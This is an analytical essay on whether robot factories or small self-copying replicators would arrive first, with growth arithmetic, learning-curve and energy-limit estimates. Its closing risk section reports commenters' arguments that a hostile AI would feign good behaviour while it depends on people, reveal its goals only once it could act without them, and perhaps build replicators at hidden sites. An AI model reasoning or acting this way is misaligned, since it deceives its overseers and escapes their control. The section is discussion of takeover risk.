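These designs matter to the dispute over size mainly because they let growth start before anyone has a complete small replicator. Metzger and colleagues' first machines use known processes and rely on imports for everything they can't make, and each later generation replaces some of those imports. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) presents this as an alternative to launching a 100-tonne factory all at once. Shubov goes further and keeps people in charge, because he thinks a fully independent factory might have to wait until humanity has settled the solar system.

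The same approach is much easier on Earth, where imports arrive by truck and engineers can repair whatever fails. A robot factory that made only half of its own parts would still add to industry's output, and its owners could automate production of the other parts in whatever order was cheapest.

Artificial microscopic replicators couldn't start this gradually. Nobody can deliver a finished part to each of a quadrillion tiny machines the way a supplier can deliver a chip to each new robot. Their imports would have to be simple enough to reach them through the surrounding liquid or air, and they would have to make everything else themselves from the first copy onwards. Engineered organisms avoid this problem because living cells can already make all their own machinery.

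Imports allow an early start, but they can't support fast growth for long. The Autofac's proposer imagines one Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, becoming a billion in three years. Each would need a one-kilogram package of imported parts. The last doubling alone would take 500 million packages in about five weeks, more than four times the number of smartphones the world makes in that time. Well before then, the Autofacs could multiply only as fast as the factories that made their electronics did, and the self-copying system would have to include a chip industry.

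## Which kind of replicator would come first

How long a head start lasts depends on how fast the later replicators double. Suppose automated factories begin with a billion tonnes of machinery and double every year. Five years later, they have grown to 32 billion tonnes, and someone switches on a 1 kg seed of small replicators. If the small replicators double every week, they match the factories' still-growing mass in about 46 weeks. If they double every two months, they take about nine years.

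The time to catch up is

t = log₂(F/s) / (1/a − 1/b),

where F is the factories' mass when the seed appears, s is the seed's mass, a is the doubling time of the small replicators and b is that of the factories. The top of the fraction is the number of doublings by which the seed is behind, about 45 in this case. The bottom is the number of doublings it gains each year, which is 51 for the weekly replicators and 5 for the slower ones. The inputs are illustrative, so the table changes them one at a time.

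| Change | Catch-up time, doubling weekly | Catch-up time, doubling every two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 weeks | 9 years |
| The seed weighs a tonne | 36 weeks | 7 years |
| The seed weighs a milligram | 66 weeks | 13 years |
| Factories start with ten times the mass | 49 weeks | 9.6 years |
| The seed appears after ten years | 51 weeks | 10 years |
| Factories double every six months | 52 weeks | 12.5 years |

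The starting mass makes little difference because growth time depends only on its logarithm. For replicators that double every week, a seed a thousand times heavier saves just ten weeks. The result depends mainly on when the small replicators arrive and how fast they double.

The faster replicator does not have to be microscopic. The Autofac, a proposed 50 kg workshop estimated to copy itself in five weeks, would catch up in a little over four years if it needed no imports.

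In both versions of the race, growth would hit physical limits before the small replicators caught up. In the slower version, the factories would weigh 16 trillion tonnes by the time the small replicators matched them, about 15 times as much as everything humans have built. At one watt per kilogram, a low figure for today's industry, they would need 16,000 terawatts, but solar cells covering all the world's land would supply only about 6,000. The factories would reach that power limit almost a year and a half before the small replicators caught up, when the replicators still had less than 1% of the factories' mass.

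The replicators that double weekly would catch up when their total mass reached 59 billion tonnes. If they took 20 MJ/kg to make, about the energy content of dry algae, growing at that rate would require about 1,300 terawatts. A good algal pond stores 4 watts per square metre, so replicators that collected energy no better than algae would have to cover two-thirds of the Earth's surface.

Freitas and Merkle point out another limit. A population of replicators that takes its materials from the ground can't keep growing exponentially if it only spreads outward from one place. A circular colony that doubles its area every week has to widen its radius by 41% a week. At a radius of 1,000 km, its edge would have to advance more than 400 km in the next week, or about 2.5 km an hour. Wind, water or many separate starting sites could postpone the problem.

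### What each kind needs before it can start

Factories have the advantage of existing already. Binder assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do people's cognitive work.

Early investors would also have a strong reason to build robots at once rather than wait for smaller replicators. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would earn back its cost in six weeks.

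However, existing industry would probably take several years to double for the first time. If the factories had doubled only once instead of five times before the seed appeared, the replicators that double weekly would catch up four weeks sooner.

Small replicators need a working design first, and finding one takes experiments. Davidson and Hadshar note that progress in some technologies might not speed up until the industrial explosion has begun, because until then researchers would lack the equipment to run enough experiments. Molecular machinery could well be one of these technologies, since researchers could test many more reactions if they had many more of the microscopes that place carbon atoms.

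But AI could start laboratory work before robot factories exist, because people could run existing laboratories under its direction. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to improve well before robots do. Developers who have trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies of it at once, whereas making the first million good humanoid robots would take years. During those years, the AI could plan each experiment in far more detail than people do and keep the equipment running day and night.

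Adding laboratories speeds up only the experiments that can run side by side. A fruit fly takes about eight days to grow from an egg to an egg-laying adult. If engineers needed 100 rounds of redesign, each based on the results of the last, testing whole flies would take more than two years, however many laboratories took part. With bacteria that grow overnight, 100 rounds would take a little over three months. Organisms that copy themselves quickly can therefore be tested quickly, which makes them more likely to be developed early than animals or large machines of equal complexity.

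### Could AI design small replicators with few experiments?

The case for small replicators coming first depends on AI needing very little trial and error. Biology shows that small replicators can exist. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* calls nature an existence proof for remarkable machines, which a sufficiently clever designer could make by using ribosomes in new ways or to build something better than ribosomes. Engineered cells have a further advantage because nobody has to build the first cell from scratch.

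An existence proof does not show how hard a design is, and readers of Davidson and Hadshar's paper disagreed sharply about that. The reader who proposed growing engineered flies into large robots thought this would probably be easier to develop than artificial nanotechnology. A critic called it silly to expect near-term AI to design organisms for arbitrary tasks. The critic wrote that this would require a superintelligent AI's understanding of biology, and that by then the question of an industrial explosion would be irrelevant.

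The proposer answered that AI of roughly human ability might be enough if it had fast, accurate simulations of chemistry and biology and plenty of computing time. The critic replied that building such simulators would require so much knowledge of biology that they would come after superintelligence. Even with good simulators, the AI would have to search an enormous number of possible designs for something that might be impossible. The proposer thought the existence of living things removed some doubts about nanotechnology, but accepted that it was unclear how hard it would be to design new ones.

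The size of the search is a weaker objection than it looks, because AI has made great progress with proteins even though a protein of only 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. A commenter under *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that one of biology's hardest problems was far easier than anyone had expected. But AlphaFold learned from many protein structures that laboratories had already measured. No comparable data exists for animals that can turn into construction robots, so an AI would have to produce much of it itself.

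The critic's claim that superintelligence would make the question irrelevant is also too strong. A superintelligent AI would start with the same factories, laboratories and living things as everyone else. If it could design a good small replicator quickly, small replicators would probably come first. How fast they copied themselves would still depend on energy and materials, and how useful they were would depend on what they could build.

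Much therefore depends on how far AI can improve through better software alone. The proposer expected that better software would probably produce a superintelligence on existing chips, and that this superintelligence would have little need to expand ordinary industry first. Davidson and Hadshar's order makes more sense if software improvement stalls and industry has to build many more chips before AI becomes capable enough. In that case, engineered organisms would come first only if they were easier to design than the most advanced nanotechnology and a moderately capable AI could design them. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* similarly argued that AI running on the initial chips may not be clever enough to design either the organisms or the nanotechnology, and that making more chips could take many years.

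Most researchers who have recently published a view on the order expect factories to come first. Davidson and Hadshar gave that order in May 2025, and Davidson and MacAskill repeated it in January 2026 while discussing the case for economies that eventually double every week. In August 2026, Binder described growth with existing technology, but expected that assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and their inventions would transform production.

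Other researchers have discussed the delay between AI becoming clever and gaining physical power, but without ranking the replicators. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks that once AI matches people at cognitive work, physical embodiment and infrastructure will be the main obstacle to its influence on the world. A guest interviewed by Wilbin describes a vastly superior AI suddenly inventing nanotechnology as the classic example of rapid physical change, and says there is a spectrum of less extreme possibilities. Nobody has built either kind of replicator, so these are judgements about how capable AI will be and when.

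### Getting faster by degrees

Factories could become faster replicators gradually, so there may be no single date on which a faster replicator arrives. Davidson and Hadshar forecast this from learning curves, which show how much cheaper a product gets as people make more of it. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same machinery can make twice as many per year, and the growth rate doubles.

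They found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected figures for other industries:

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy are based on research spending instead of units produced, so applying them to robots assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

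Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. If the improvement arrives in steps, growth goes as follows:

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time so far | Machinery compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 times |
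| 13 to 15 | 3 weeks | 5.8 years | 32,768 times |

Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the group before, so the arithmetic gives infinite growth by the end of the sixth year. If the growth rate doubled after every doubling, that point would come at the end of the second year, and if it doubled after every five doublings, at the end of the tenth.

If factories learned in this way, small replicators that appeared after five years and doubled every two months would never catch up, because within about three months the factories would be doubling faster. Even the replicators that doubled weekly would have to catch up before the factories' doubling time fell below a week. A small replicator that doubles slowly is therefore much less useful if ordinary factories are still improving.

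Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how fast doublings could become before the Earth is full of robots. They assume that robots can use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or 10¹⁶ watts, and that each robot needs 100 watts, as much as a human body uses. That is enough for 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots produced so far. If cost halves with every three doublings in the number of robots produced, a billionfold increase makes doubling a thousand times faster, cutting the doubling time from a year to about nine hours. If each halving of cost takes five doublings, the doubling time falls to a few days, and if it takes only one, to less than a second.

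A population that large could not double in nine hours. If the robots weighed 70 kg each and took 100 MJ/kg to make, building another 10¹⁴ of them in that time would require about 100 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even at 10 MJ/kg, it would require about ten times the power of that sunlight. The estimate includes the power to run the robots but not the power to build them, which matters far more when doubling is so fast.

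Counting only humanoid robots also makes the route to faster doubling look longer than it is. Because so few exist today, their number could double many times while steel mills and power stations hardly grew. Davidson and Hadshar warn that they have left out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which could hold back growth if it improved more slowly than the robots.

Starting from the billion tonnes of machinery in the race leaves room for far fewer doublings. After nine doublings, the machinery would weigh 512 billion tonnes. On the learning curve, the next doubling should take six and a half weeks, but if making machines takes 100 MJ/kg, this would use 13,000 terawatts, more than twice what solar cells on all the world's land could supply. Growth would therefore run short of energy when the machinery was doubling roughly every three months. If machines took only a tenth of the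 energy to make, growth could continue until doublings took about six weeks.

An industry could also speed up by designing for fast growth from the beginning. The plastic-film solar power system that could double in 16 days depends on panels and factories designed this way. Engineers could do that while the industry was still small, without waiting for nine or ten doublings of experience.

Readers also questioned whether AI would follow the same learning curves as people. One argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from every machine and so need fewer doublings. One of the paper's authors thought this would mostly be a one-time gain. If people could reach one-month doublings with 100 billion robots, an AI that learned ten times as much from each robot would reach them with 10 billion, and then continue along the same curve.

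The reader answered that better understanding can replace a great many trials. For example, modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge on the first attempt, while an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. The author accepted that a superintelligence might find new ways of developing technology that bring similarly large gains. A tenfold gain equals a little over three doublings of experience, which take more than three years at the start of the example. A thousandfold gain equals ten doublings, or more than five years. AI that learned that efficiently might develop small, fast machines before factories had grown much.

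### Mixed routes

Factories and small machines could also grow together. Chip plants already make tiny components, and automated factories might make large numbers of microscopic machines that cannot copy themselves. These machines could be very productive, but their numbers would grow only as fast as the factories that made them.

If the small machines could copy themselves, factories could supply the first ones and any simple chemicals they needed. A very large first batch would not be worth much delay, because starting with a tonne instead of a kilogram saves only ten weeks at weekly doubling. Factories would help more by providing laboratories that brought the design forward by a year.

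Small organisms could also help factories to grow. Suppose an industry doubles every year, and organisms that require almost nothing from it take over half of its work. The industry then needs only half as much equipment for the same output, so it can double in six months. If organisms took over 90% of the work, doubling would take about five weeks. The remaining tenth would still limit growth, and would probably include the hardest things to replace. Machinery, construction and basic metals make up more than two-fifths of the fastest-growing mix in Binder's model, and no known organism makes steel or machine tools.

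*If Drexler Is Wrong* proposes a closer combination, a species that divides its labour as ants do and carries plans for large machines in its DNA. Its members would build facilities such as nuclear power stations and chip plants. A gram of DNA can store about 215 million gigabytes, so the plans would easily fit. Carrying them out would be much harder, for the same reasons that it is hard to get flies to assemble a pump. According to the essay, these organisms would probably double more slowly than microbes overall, but their "spores" could multiply very fast. That would supply a large workforce quickly, but it would not shorten the time needed to build a chip plant.

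If none of this worked, the essayist would fall back on robot factories that copy themselves, arguing from the Autofac's five-week copying time that they would be fast enough.

A commenter asked why there would be no intermediate stage in which a system makes most of its own parts but buys some processed inputs. Machine shops can already make most of the components of a machine shop. The commenter guessed that one shop would need about five years to make those components, even leaving out electronics, the hardest tool steels and perhaps bearings, because it would spend much of its time on repetitive jobs like making screws. Such a shop would grow more slowly than the economy around it, and its owner would do better to buy screws from a specialist.

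The two estimates of copying time differ by a factor of 50. The essayist is probably right that large replicators could eventually do most of what people expect from small ones. But a system that doubles every five weeks would affect the world very differently from one that takes five years, even if both were the size of a workshop.

### What the order would mean for risk

An AI that wanted to act against people would first have to stop depending on them. If factories came first, it would depend for years on the people who run mines, ships, power stations and chip plants. A commenter under *If Drexler Is Wrong* expects that AI alignment (making an AI's goals match what people intend) would seem to have succeeded brilliantly during this time. Even a hostile AI would be helpful to everyone and would encourage investors and governments to build robot factories. People would find out what it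 really wanted only once the factories could run without them. On this argument, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of good intentions, because hostile and well-meaning AIs would both behave well while they needed people.

Small replicators could shorten this period of dependence. The essayist argues that an AI confident in its designs for biological and mechanical hybrids could do without human civilisation and not worry about losing its industry in the long run. The same commenter points out that engineered biology offers no obvious way to make the chips an AI runs on. An AI with only engineered organisms would have to use existing chips until they wore out, or use the organisms to rebuild a chip industry. Even if small replicators arrived first, AI might still depend on human factories for some time.

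Robot factories would also be easier to notice. The commenter thinks almost anyone would see the danger in a factory with robot guards. The essayist is less reassured, because the first self-copying machines could come from a hidden site or an ordinary factory, and growth could be well under way before anyone noticed. Even if people did notice the factories, they might welcome them, especially if they were profitable.

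How much warning outsiders got would depend mostly on how fast the replicators doubled. Suppose outsiders noticed the population when it was 1% of the size at which they could no longer stop it. It would reach that size after six to seven more doublings, which would take six to seven years if it doubled yearly, or six to seven weeks if it doubled weekly. If they noticed it at one millionth of that size, they would have about 20 years or 20 weeks.

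Extra time would help only if people used it. The commenter suggests that if AI were only slightly superhuman and had nothing better than robot factories, people might get "two or three shots at alignment". They would still have to agree on what to do, possibly while the AI was advising their leaders. Another commenter thinks that AIs somewhat smarter than people might see more powerful AI as a threat and use their influence to slow its development. That would give people more time whichever kind of replicator came first, but only if the early AIs had that influence and wanted to use it this way.

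Factories would bring other dangers even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Binder argues that a country with a small population but an automated industry could produce far more weapons than a much more populous rival, with no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. Governments would also need their citizens less as taxpayers and soldiers, which would weaken one of the main reasons governments have to answer to citizens. He compares this with rulers who live off oil revenue and can ignore their people.

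Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, and whether they could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial one. That outcome would be more likely if factories came first, since growth would then depend on land, power stations, existing industry and permission to build. Small replicators would give a bigger advantage to whoever had the best designers and laboratories.

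Fast replicators would also make small leads more dangerous. If production doubled every week, a country two weeks ahead would have four times its rival's output. If production doubled every year, it would need a two-year lead to have the same advantage.
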